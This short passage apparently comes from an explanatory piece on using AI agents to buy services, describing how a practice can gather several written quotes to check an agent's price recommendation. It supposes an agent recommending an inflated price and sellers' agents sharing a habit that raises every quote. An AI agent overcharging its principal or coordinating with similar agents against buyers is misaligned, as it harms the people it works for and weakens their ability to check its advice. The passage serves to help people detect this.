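The practice can get a rough market price by having its agent request written quotes from several sellers for the same number of users, contract length and support. If three sellers quote $98, $101 and $103, an agent that recommends paying $112 has to justify the difference. The comparison is weaker if all three sellers use P's agents, since a habit shared by those agents could raise every quote.
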